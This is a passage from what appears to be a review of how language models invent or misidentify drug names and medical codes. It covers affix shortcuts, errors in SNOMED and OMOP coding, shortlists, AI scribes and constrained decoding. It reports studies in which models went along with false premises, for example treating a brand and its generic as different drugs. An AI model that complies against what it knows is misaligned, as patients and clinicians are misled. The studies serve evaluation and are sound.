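4. They measured how much the probability of the affix-based answer rose. A large rise means that the copied activations carried information from the affix.

Across 168 cases, copying activations had strong effects at the last token of the drug name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. This suggests that the model determines the class soon after it processes the name, then carries the result to the point where it produces its answer. Copying activations from words in which only the first part of the name was real had much less effect. Results for Qwen were similar.

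Mo and colleagues also found a direction in OLMo's layer 8 activations along which they could push the model towards or away from relying on the affix. A strong push away from the affix moved 84% of the fake drugs that the model had confidently defined towards "non-existent drug". A push the other way moved 76% of those it had confidently rejected towards the affix's definition. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. Developers with access to a model's activations might be able to use such a direction to monitor or reduce reliance on affixes, but users of ordinary commercial chatbots cannot.

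In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, an independent study of two 8B models, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found evidence pointing to the early layers. They asked the models which of two compounds belonged to a group such as vasoconstrictors. Patching had its effect in about the first ten layers, mostly at tokens in the middle of the group's name. They patched the group's name, while Mo and colleagues patched the drug's name. The two studies therefore agree on where models process drug classes, but this agreement does not confirm the affix shortcut.

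All this internal evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger models in the behavioural tests also treated fake drugs as real, but it is unknown whether they process the affix the same way.

### Why the wrong answer is likely to be on the list

Suppose a formulary lists five drugs with the same affix, and a model has learned what the affix means but little about the individual drugs. If a doctor's note calls for one of the five, the model can rule out the rest of the formulary, but it has little basis for choosing among the five except how often each name appeared in its training text. If it picks the wrong drug, it will probably pick another from the same class, often a more common one.

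A sibling drug passes the membership check and looks plausible to a busy reader, but siblings can differ in dose, side effects and purpose. Someone who believed OLMo's descriptions would have rejected antazoline when it was a suitable treatment and attributed other drugs' trial results to seliciclib.

This consequence is an inference, because Mo and colleagues gave models a drug's name and asked about the drug, while a prescribing tool gives the model a patient's details and asks for a drug name. A model that attributes naphazoline's properties to antazoline seems likely to confuse the two when choosing a name as well. Testing this directly would require real cases with known answers and a count of how many wrong answers were siblings of the correct drug.

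### Brand names

Brand names usually have no class affix, so a model has to learn each one separately. In 2024 Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in questions from two medical question sets (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*). The models did worse, even though the correct answers were unchanged. One possible reason is that public training datasets contained many of the test questions. A model that has memorised a question may get it wrong when a familiar name in it changes.

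*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models apply what they know about drug names when a request contradicts it. The study used 50 pairs of brand and generic names that the models could match almost perfectly. Each request treated the two names as different drugs, like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B complied 47 times. Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21 of the 50 requests.

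The models did better when the prompt gave them permission to refuse and told them to recall the facts about the drugs first. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 8B refused 66% outright but gave no correct reason, so it may have become more reluctant to comply without using what it knew about the names.

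A model that knows two names belong to one drug may not act on that knowledge when a user's request implies otherwise. Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models further on 300 such requests paired with refusals. After this training, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12. But the retraining also left the two models complying with only 15 and 12 of 20 logical requests.

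Newer models still give the wrong active ingredients for brand-name drugs. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) gave 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.2 and Claude Opus 5, three times each. The prescriptions rarely named the active ingredient, so the models had to supply it from memory. In 600 runs per model, each made between 446 and 600 medication fabrications, which included both invented drug entries and wrong ingredients for real entries. Wrong ingredients were more common.

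The answer key accepted synonyms for an ingredient but counted a different drug from the same class as an error. The published totals do not show how many errors were of this kind. Somil and colleagues attributed most of the fabrications to gaps in pharmacological knowledge. Some may have come from misread handwriting, since a model that mistakes one brand name for another will give the wrong ingredient even if it knows what both brands contain.

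Two brands can also share most of a name, as with Tavist (clemastine) and Tavist ND (loratadine), which are both antihistamines. In *DrugRAG*, Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 141 questions from a pharmacy exam course and noticed that several repeatedly confused the two, but they give no count. The similar spelling, the shared drug class or the shared brand could explain the mistake.

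The Tavist case resembles the LASA errors that people make, but none of these experiments tested models systematically on the pairs in ISMP's list. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* covers the detection of misspellings, not of correctly spelled names of the wrong drug. A proper test would give a model cases that call for one drug of a listed pair and count how often it chose the other. It would also need a comparison drug from the same class with a dissimilar name, to separate the effect of spelling from the effect of drug class.

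### Chinese names read literally

Many traditional Chinese medicines have descriptive names that can mislead, such as New Snow Tablets, which contain no snow. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. Every model got most of them wrong, often by taking the ingredients from the name. For a medicine named after a herb, such as Compound Danshen Tablets, GPT-3.5-Turbo listed only that herb, while most of the other models also listed some common herbs.

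In a second test, the models had to say whether a list of ingredients matched a medicine. Half the lists were correct, and in the rest the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients. The models were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Giving one of them the ten most relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its accuracy to 82%. The models were small or, like GPT-3.5-Turbo, old, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result resembles the affix shortcut, even though this naming system has no class affixes. A herb taken from the medicine's name is also a real ingredient, so it would pass a membership check.

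### When the user supplies the invented item

A false name can also enter through the prompt, because of a typing error, a bad transcription or a mistaken patient. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote fictional patient cases with one invented detail in each. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, these details were things such as diseases, symptoms and tests, so the study did not test drug names directly.

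Omar and colleagues found that models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A one-line warning in the prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, made no significant difference. This suggests that the models' most probable replies already accepted the false detail, and that the errors were not due to chance in picking tokens.

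The same group tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a software vendor, GPT-5 was misled 65% of the time by default and 7.67% of the time with mitigation. On those figures, it was about as easy to mislead as the average earlier model, but mitigation reduced its errors much more.

In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle invented medicines. Mo and colleagues report that models mistook the names of Pokémon, characters from a Japanese game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Checking each name on the list against a drug formulary before the model reads it could catch this error.

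False premises still mislead some more recent models. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan) reports how five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, answered 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a treatment protocol or a type of brace. Of the 500 replies, 449 contained unsupported content, mostly citations that the researchers could not verify, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that could have changed a patient's treatment. The coding rules largely confined such errors to the 45 false-premise questions, so the rate on those questions was higher than 13%.

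Larger models do better on only some tests of this kind. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a trade report on a study in The Lancet Digital Health, describes models endorsing false medical statements, especially in text written like a hospital discharge note. Larger models tended to do so less, with exceptions, but they were more easily misled in the multiple-choice test of fake drugs. Resisting a false claim and doubting a plausible name may be different skills, and a hospital would need to test both.

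### Why a model guesses

Part of the explanation is that the first stage of training rewards likely text rather than true text, as *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing*, a 2026 review, points out. In a drug reference, the words "the active ingredient is" are followed by the name of an ingredient and almost never by "I do not know". For an unfamiliar drug, training therefore rewards a model for spreading probability over plausible ingredients, with more on the common ones.

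One model that Li and colleagues tested, which had special training in Chinese medicine, listed liquorice as an ingredient in 153 of the 220 Chinese medicines, though only 55 contain it. It overused every herb found in more than a tenth of the medicines and never listed many of the rare ones. If software usually picks the most probable token, even a modestly higher probability for liquorice can put it in many answers.

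Tests can reinforce guessing. Kazemzadeh and colleagues scored their pharmacy questions in the usual way, by percentage correct, and marked ambiguous answers as wrong. "I do not know" therefore scores zero, while a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 points on average. Training a model to raise such a score, or choosing the model with the highest one, will favour guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points and "I do not know" earns zero, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average:

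p − c × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%, so a model with a 40% chance of being right should decline to answer. With a penalty of three points, the threshold rises to 75%. A hospital could set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong drug would do, although the model would also need a reliable estimate of its chance of being right.

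Later training can also encourage wrong answers, for a different reason. Developers adjust models to give replies that people find helpful, and Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance they found to too much emphasis on helpfulness. The models could match the brand and generic names, so a lack of knowledge did not cause the compliance. Agreeing with a false premise and guessing an unknown ingredient may therefore need different remedies.

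Somil and colleagues' prescription test shows how hard it is for models to leave empty fields blank while still filling in fields that are hard to read but that a person can make out. GPT-5.6 filled in about 7% of the empty fields and Claude Opus 5 about 21%, but GPT-5.6 left slightly more of the hard-to-read fields blank, at 22% compared with 20%. Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated the least overall but left the most hard-to-read fields blank, at 24%.

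## Invented entries and real entries for the wrong thing

In most of the experiments so far, the question named the drug. Record-keeping software instead gives the model a phrase, such as a line from a doctor's note, and the model must return the matching entry from the list, usually as a code. Researchers who test this task can count invalid answers separately from valid but wrong ones, but not all do.

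### Forty-eight drug terms

OMOP, a standard format that hospitals use to pool records for research, gives every drug, diagnosis and test a number. Chest pain, for example, is 77670. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could supply the numbers for 48 medication terms. They chose drugs because drug terms vary less than other medical terms, which should make the task easier.

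Working from memory, the model got none of the 48 right. Five of its numbers (10.4%) did not exist. The other 43 (89.6%) existed but did not belong to the names the model wrote beside them. A membership check would have passed those 43 wrong answers.

The split is probably lopsided because of how OMOP assigns numbers. They are plain integers and millions are in use, so a made-up number often belongs to a real entry. The model had to return a name with each number, so software that looked up each number's official name and compared it with the model's could have caught all 43.

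The researchers then connected the model to Athena, the online catalogue of OMOP terms. The model interprets the user's text ("CP" becomes "chest pain"), searches Athena for the term, and picks one of the candidates. With this tool it succeeded on all 48 terms and took about three seconds longer per term. But Ahn and colleagues define success as finding an existing number and name "regardless of clinical appropriateness", so a real entry for the wrong drug could count. The system ran on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, both now old, and the paper does not give separate results for them.

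A second test did measure relevance, using 150 terms for drugs, procedures and measurements that people at a Texas health university had already coded by hand. Independent experts rated both sets of codes. The tool found an existing entry for all 150 terms. Of the 142 terms that the human coders had also managed to code, the model's choice was optimal for 99 and completely wrong for 12, while the human coders were completely wrong for 35. The model therefore chose a completely wrong entry for about one in twelve of these terms, even though every entry it chose was real.

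The word "hallucination" can blur the same distinction. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes software for ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses, and has "Zero-Hallucination" in its subtitle. The paper's guarantee rules out only invalid codes, not valid codes that are wrong.

### Coding discharge summaries

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, ran a much more detailed test on SNOMED CT with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their data were 272 anonymised discharge summaries, the reports a hospital writes when a patient leaves. They kept 68 of these, with about 24,000 labelled phrases, for testing. Each model worked in four settings:

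- **Supplied phrases:** the model received the summary and the phrases to code, and wrote a code for each.
- **End to end:** the model found the phrases itself, gave their positions by counting characters, and wrote the codes.
- **Own mentions:** the model found the phrases and wrote the codes, but copied out each phrase instead of counting characters.
- **Shortlist:** the model copied out the phrases, a search step fetched five SNOMED CT concepts for each, and the model chose among them.

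When the researchers supplied the phrases, the model had to give exactly one code for each, so each answer is one of the three kinds defined earlier. The table adds the 48 drug terms for comparison. For the discharge summaries, the last column is 100% minus the published shares of correct and non-existent codes.

| Test, without a search tool | Correct | Invalid | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
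| 48 drug terms, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Discharge summaries, GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% | 55.9% |
| Discharge summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% | 41.1% |
| Discharge summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% | 41.9% |

In every row, valid but wrong answers outnumber invalid ones by at least two to one. Of the codes that existed, only 35% (GPT-5.2) to 52% (Opus) were right, so a hospital that filtered out every invented code would still be left with many wrong ones.

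Invented codes make up a larger share when each distinct code is counted once. On that count, 34% to 53% of the codes in this setting did not exist, and the figure reached 55% for Sonnet working end to end. The two counts differ because a model repeats common real codes many times, while most of its invented codes appear only once or a few times. A list of known bad codes would therefore be a poor filter.

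The models invented more codes when they were given phrases to code than when they chose their own, which Born and colleagues call a paradox. For Opus, the share of invented codes rose from 10.9% to 13.6% with supplied phrases. This may be because a model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it cannot code. In the own-mentions setting, the models found only 32% to 55% of the labelled phrases, whereas the prompt with supplied phrases required a code for every one.

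When a model isn't forced to answer, its most common error can be leaving codes out. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026) asked older models for the codes that define drugs and outcomes in research protocols, in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*. Of the 364 errors, 268 were omissions, 18 were well-formed codes for something unrelated, and 5 were malformed or non-existent codes.

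### The failed check digit

Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which a formula computes from the other digits. In 233604007, the code for pneumonia, the check digit is 7, and the two zeros before it show that the code identifies a concept rather than, say, a link between concepts. If someone mistypes any single digit, the check fails, and software can reject the code without looking it up.

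In most settings, more than 99% of the invented codes failed this check. If the models had chosen the last digit at random, only about 90% would have failed. The higher rate would fit a model that reproduces real codes with one digit wrong, an error the formula always catches, but Born and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Verifying the check digit takes little computation and removes nearly all the invented codes. It does not catch valid but wrong answers, because a real code for the wrong disease has a correct check digit. OMOP numbers have no check digit, so the only way to detect an invented one is to look it up.

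### Blood tests, old codes and foreign codes

The phrases that most often led to invented codes were short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell) and RDW (how much the cells vary in size). The models invented codes even where a real one existed. Of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes, at least half had a real code in the answer key, and when the phrases were supplied, all of them did. Rarity explains little, since the correlation between a concept's frequency in hospital notes and the rate of invented codes was only −0.04.

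GPT-5.2 often answered with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests, instead of SNOMED CT. For MCV it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct LOINC code for that test. At other times it gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the size of a tumour. A check against SNOMED CT rejects both codes, although only the second is for the wrong thing.

Without a shortlist, 3.6% to 4.7% of each model's distinct codes had been withdrawn from SNOMED CT, compared with about 0.6% with a shortlist. These codes have correct check digits and still appear in SNOMED CT's files, marked as inactive, so a membership check has to test a code's status as well as its number.

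The models also mixed codes from different national and company editions. With supplied phrases, Opus used codes from two editions, those of the UK's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. GPT-5.2 used codes from eight editions and Sonnet from five. These codes could cause trouble for a hospital that exchanges records with others, but they can't account for much of the total, because well-formed codes missing from the US edition, which include these, made up at most 1.3% of any model's distinct codes.

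### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Born and colleagues work for emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to relabel the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the new labels, including some correct ones. The code counted as correct is therefore often the one that emtelligent's software would assign. The researchers acknowledge this bias and do not treat their system's score as a fair comparison. The bias affects the accuracy figures, but not the counts of invented, malformed or withdrawn codes, which depend only on SNOMED CT.

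KIRI, a dictionary-based program from another team, gives a fairer comparison. Its precision, the share of its codes that were right, was 77%, and it invented none because it can only output codes from its dictionary. Unlike the language models, it had the advantage of training on the relabelled summaries.

The answer key also leaves out medicinal products and substances, so the study does not measure accuracy on drug codes. The researchers nevertheless prompted the models to include medications when choosing their own phrases, so some correct drug codes may have counted as errors. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which had lowered accuracy in the researchers' trial runs.

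### A shortlist of five

With the shortlist, invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none, while Opus and Sonnet produced one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" (a finding on brain scans) and "foot drop". Both were possible because the prompt asked the models to choose from the list but didn't force them to. Constrained decoding would have prevented them.

However, precision was only 16% to 20% with the shortlist, compared with 68% to 72% when the models named their own mentions and wrote codes from memory. The models also found fewer of the labelled concepts with the shortlist, 23% to 25% compared with 32% to 55%. The shortlist removed nearly every invalid answer, but on these figures it made the models much less accurate.

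Another score in the same study moved the opposite way, so a hospital's view of the shortlist would depend on which score it read. For each concept, this overlap score divides the text that both the model and the answer key assign to it by the text that either assigns to it. The average over all concepts rose from 5–9% with own mentions to 12–15% with the shortlist, perhaps partly because every different invented code adds another concept with a score of zero.

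Many of the shortlist answers were probably close to the right concept. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, the overlap score in the shortlist setting rose to between 41% and 45%, the language models' highest scores in any setting. But they measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the search step had also used embeddings to fetch the candidates, so the measure favours answers from the shortlist. Amazon's medical coding service, which they also tested, made clearer near-miss substitutions, such as answering "Adverse reaction" where the key had "Adverse reaction to drug".

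The researchers tried only one search design, which compared the copied phrase, without its surrounding sentence, to the official names of SNOMED CT concepts and returned the five closest. A phrase like "Plt" (platelets) has little in common with any official name, so the right concept may often have been missing from the five. The published scores do not separate these search failures from wrong choices by the model.

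### A smaller list and a better search

Shortlists can work far better than this, as de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues found in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025). They tested 33 models on 437 search terms that users had typed in Brazilian Portuguese. The codes came from the International Classification of Primary Care, which family doctors use and which has only about 1,300 categories. For each term, a search engine fetched 10 to 200 results from 73,563 expressions already linked to codes, including slang and acronyms. Each model then chose a code or left the answer empty.

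The researchers scored the models by F1, which in this study works out as:

F1 = 2 × correct codes / (2 × correct codes + wrong codes + answers wrongly left empty)

With their best shortlist length, 28 of the 33 models scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.85. The top score was 0.874, for GPT-4.5-preview. Most models almost never returned an invalid code.

Always taking the first search result, without a language model, scored 0.804. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.765, when given ten results. Even in GPT-4.5-preview's best run, 19% of the codes it chose were marked wrong. Since so few codes were invalid, nearly all of the wrong ones must have been real codes for something else. The researchers found mistakes in the answer key, though, so some of these codes may have been right.

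The two studies differ in almost everything that affects a search. SNOMED CT has hundreds of times as many entries as the primary-care list. Born and colleagues searched only official names, while the Brazilian index contained the words people use. A wrong pick also mattered less in the Brazilian study, because many expressions shared a code. In the example the researchers print, the results of a search for "dor coluna" (back pain) contain only three different codes. The Brazilian study used older models, so its better results can't be due to better models.

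### The ceiling

A model that must choose from a shortlist cannot give the right answer if the search step missed it. Its accuracy is therefore the product of two rates:

share correct = share of cases with the right entry on the shortlist × share of those in which the model picks it

Suppose the search puts the right entry on the shortlist in 90% of cases, and the model picks it in 95% of those. The system then returns the right entry in 85.5% of cases. A perfect model would raise that only to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, every entry on the shortlist is wrong, so the model can avoid an error only by leaving the answer empty.

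*AskGLP1* (2026) shows how large the loss can be with a recent model. Its software matches patients' online comments about weight-loss and diabetes drugs to MedDRA, a terminology that drug regulators use. A search step fetches ten terms, and GPT-6 Luna picks one or none. On the reasons people gave for taking a drug, human annotators who saw the same ten terms agreed with the model in 89 of 100 cases. When the researchers also counted cases where the right term was missing from the shortlist as errors, accuracy fell to 81%. An evaluation doesn't count these errors if its human judges see the same shortlist as the model.

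The choice of candidates can also limit accuracy. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) used a candidate list containing only concepts that occurred in 204 training summaries. The list lacked the right concept in 9.66% of the test cases, so no method of ranking the candidates could exceed about 90% accuracy.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that takes the diagnosis code a model wrote, collects neighbouring codes from the same branch of the hierarchy, and has a model choose again from that shortlist. This worked in one case because the correct code, M25.562 (pain in the left knee), was a sibling of the wrong one. In another case, the model wrote R78.71 (an abnormal level of lead in the blood) when the correct code was R79.9 (an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry). R79.9 is on a different branch, so it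 was not on the shortlist, and the second choice, R78.9, was closer in meaning but still wrong.

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right entry, but it also gives the model more wrong entries to choose from. In the Brazilian test, GPT-4.5-preview's score rose from 0.856 with 10 results to 0.874 with 100, then slipped to 0.871 with 200. The score of a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 0.51 with 10 results to 0.13 with 100.

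De Almeida and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect search engine would help by counting only the cases in which the shortlist included a correct code. Scores rose by about 4% at most. That figure probably understates the effect of a missing code, because their F1 does not penalise a model for leaving the answer empty when the shortlist has no suitable code, but the models often chose a code anyway.

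The gap can be wider for brand names. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) tested an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh and matches them to a dictionary of brands. The dictionary lacked 26% of the written names, and the app passed those names to a person. It wrongly accepted only 2 of 89 test lines, but such mistakes can be serious. The app mistook "Napa" syrup, a brand of paracetamol, for a morphine syrup and issued three false warnings about morphine interactions.

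### Names from the model, codes from software

Since models remember names better than codes, some developers let the model write only the name. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a collection of artificial patient records, used a model to extract the findings from exam questions but discarded every SNOMED CT code the model proposed. For laboratory tests, it matched the names to LOINC codes with ordinary software instead of a model.

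*RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this division of labour works for drugs. Its program turns messy entries, such as "POTASS. CL 10MEQ @@", into RxNorm codes for the active ingredients. The model lists the ingredients by name, and the software then finds the codes. On 22,624 distinct entries from a US health survey, matching by spelling alone scored an F1 of 0.859. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.966, and adding GPT-5-nano raised it to 0.906. The model helped most with misspelled, shortened and brand names.

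In most of the remaining errors, the program chose a valid entry but the wrong one, such as vitamin D instead of cholecalciferol, which is one form of vitamin D, or the wrong salt of a drug. Korpela and colleagues attribute these errors to the flexibility that lets a model match misspelled names, because it can also cause the model to miss small chemical differences.

Their answer key may itself contain a near-miss substitution. In a published sample, "DIPHEN-ATROP" stands for diphenhydramine (an antihistamine) and atropine. The abbreviation more likely means diphenoxylate and atropine, a common medicine for diarrhoea. If so, the key would count the right drug as a wrong answer.

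### Wrong ingredients on real prescription lines

Software can find the code for a correct name, but it can't fix a wrong name. In the test of handwritten Indian prescriptions described earlier, most medication fabrications were wrong ingredients for real drugs. Somil and colleagues call these "invented", but the term also covers real ingredients that belong to a different brand, and those would pass a membership check.

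The models scored 47% to 58% on the medicines and 76% to 79% on the rest of the prescription. Some of that gap comes from the marking, since a nearly correct answer earned nothing in the medicine table but partial credit elsewhere.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that an LLM system reviewing British patient records misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three separate reviews. The system treated it as containing clopidogrel (which prevents blood clots) in one review, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in the third. This variation suggests that the system was guessing each time rather than repeating a false fact it had learned. All three guesses were real drugs or drug classes, and they led to unsafe recommendations. Looking up the brand in the NHS drug dictionary would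 have prevented these errors. However, a lookup would not have prevented most of the system's failures, because factual errors of all kinds made up only 14% of them.

### Names that AI scribes mishear

AI scribes can also introduce a wrong drug name, because the software has to recognise the spoken word before anyone can look it up. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another, so the usual error rate for speech recognition is a poor guide to safety.

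Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) counted errors in drug names in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses acted out 100 test interviews about patients' medicines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up the recordings. From video with sound, it got 363 of 372 drug names right (98%). From sound alone, it got 297 right (80%), largely because it could not see the packets. Across all the details in the records, it left out 358 items when it had sound alone and 10 when it also had video.

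The model still gave valid but wrong answers when it had video. Eight of the nine drug-name errors were wrong names, and one was an omission. Five of the eight involved combination products. In one, the model recorded dutasteride/tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate, as solifenacin/tamsulosin, which contains a drug for an overactive bladder. The interviews were staged in good light with new labels, so errors may be more common in a clinic.

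Commercial scribes make similar mistakes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for cramps. Another listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. A third gave the patient's name, which was inaudible, as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

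Of the 565 notes, 31% contained at least one verified error, but the study gives no separate rate for drug names. AI models did most of the reviewing, and in a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict a standard they were told to apply. Doctors checked 33 of the verified errors and upheld 32.

Some transcription errors don't produce a real drug name. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* mentions a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which a reader would spot at once. A second model can repair some recognition errors, but it can also add drugs. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected transcripts from a speech recognition program. Its versions had 44 fewer substitutions among medications than the originals, but 12 more insertions, which are transcribed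 words the speaker never said.

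## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Constrained decoding enforces the list while the model writes its answer. Most of the tests described so far instead used a prompt to tell the model to stay on the list, or a program to check the answer afterwards.

### Three drugs as a tree

Suppose a small formulary lists three drugs: hydralazine for high blood pressure, hydroxyzine for itching and anxiety, and hydroxychloroquine for malaria and lupus. The software first turns the list into a prefix tree, or trie, in which names share a path until their spellings differ. The table shows the tree for a simplified set of tokens.

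| Text so far | Tokens the software permits | A token it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | hydr | am |
| hydr | alazine, oxy | ochlorothiazide |
| hydroxy | zine, chloroquine | urea |
| a complete name | the end marker | any other token |

The blocked token "ochlorothiazide" would complete hydrochlorothiazide, and "urea" would complete hydroxyurea. Both are real drugs, but this formulary does not list them.

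Generation then runs as follows:

1. The software starts at the root of the tree.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as it would without a constraint.
3. The software finds the tokens that lead from the current position towards a listed name, and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token, moves to the matching position in the tree and returns to step 2, until it picks the end marker.

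The rescaling in step 4 is a division:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of all permitted tokens

If the only two permitted tokens had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, they now have 0.75 and 0.25.

When the tree allows only one next token, renormalizing gives that token a probability of one, however unlikely the model had rated it. All three names in the tree begin with "hydr", so the software would force that token even if the doctor's note called for amoxicillin. If the note called for hydrochlorothiazide, which is not in the tree, the model would probably have written "hydr" anyway, but it would then have to complete the name of one of the three listed drugs.

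A model can split a name into tokens at different points, so its tokens may not match the branches of the tree. It might write hydroxyzine as "hydroxy" and "zine", or as "hydr" and "oxyzine". *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) builds the tree from single characters to allow for this. The software permits a token if all its characters follow a path in the tree, and blocks it if it runs past the end of a name. Some entries begin with another entry, as "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" begins with "Naproxen". After "Naproxen", the software therefore permits both the end marker and any token that continues the longer name.

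The tree can be large without slowing the model much. With 10,000 entries, Xu and Bouyarmane's software took about 40 milliseconds to prepare and less than a millionth of a second per step to look up the permitted tokens. In one test with 1,000 entries, their system handled about twice as many requests per second as the same model unconstrained, because it stopped as soon as a name was complete.

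Commercial services set much lower limits. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists a limit of 1,000 values in total. A single list of more than 250 values can contain at most 15,000 characters, enough for about 555 entries the length of "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". The American version of ICD-10, by comparison, has 74,719 codes. A hospital with a longer list can run its own model, or send the service a shortlist with each request and accept the risk that the shortlist omits the right entry.

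### From one name to a whole form

A drug order has several parts, so developers usually ask the model to fill in a form. The common format is JSON, in which each field has a name and a value:

`{"drug": "hydroxyzine", "dose_mg": 25, "reason": "itching"}`

The developer describes the form in a schema, which sets the type of each field. An enumerated field, or enum, accepts only values from a fixed list. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next, which covers the brackets and field names as well as the values. When the model reaches the drug field, the prefix tree limits it to tokens that continue a name on the list. After the closing quotation mark, the grammar requires the next field.

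The method predates today's chatbots. *An end-to-end Generative Retrieval Method for Sponsored Search Engine* (2019) describes an advertising system that used a prefix tree to turn search queries into keywords from a closed set. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, 2020) applied the idea to about six million Wikipedia titles, using a tree of about 600 megabytes. They left out the rescaling step because results were better without it. Omitting it could change how the system ranked the permitted titles, but blocked tokens still could not be selected. *GenIE* (2021) added a second tree so that its model could write facts made of two listed entities and a listed relation.

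These systems needed special-purpose code and a model trained for the task. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) replaced the code with a general grammar and used LLaMA and Vicuna models without further training. In its largest test, the models extracted facts from text using the names of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations in Wikidata, a public database. Checking the grammar took no longer than the model's computation.

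At that time the method did not work with OpenAI's models, because outside developers could not see or change the probabilities at each step. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since built it into their own services. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that all three compile a developer's schema into rules that restrict which tokens the model can generate, though each supports only part of the schema language. Anthropic began a public trial in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025).

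### The guarantee and its proof

If the blocking is exact and generation finishes, the output is provably on the list. *ChopChop* (2025), a paper on constraining program code, calls a partial text "completable" if some continuation would satisfy the constraint. In a formulary, a partial text is completable if at least one listed name begins with it.

1. Before the first token the text is empty. Every name begins with the empty text, so it is completable.
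2. If the text is completable, the software permits only tokens that keep it completable.
3. The text is therefore completable after every step.
4. The software permits the end marker only when the text is a complete listed name. Any finished output is therefore a listed name.

With a finite list, generation must also end, because each token uses up at least one character of a name. The model can't get stuck partway through a name, provided it has a token for each individual character.

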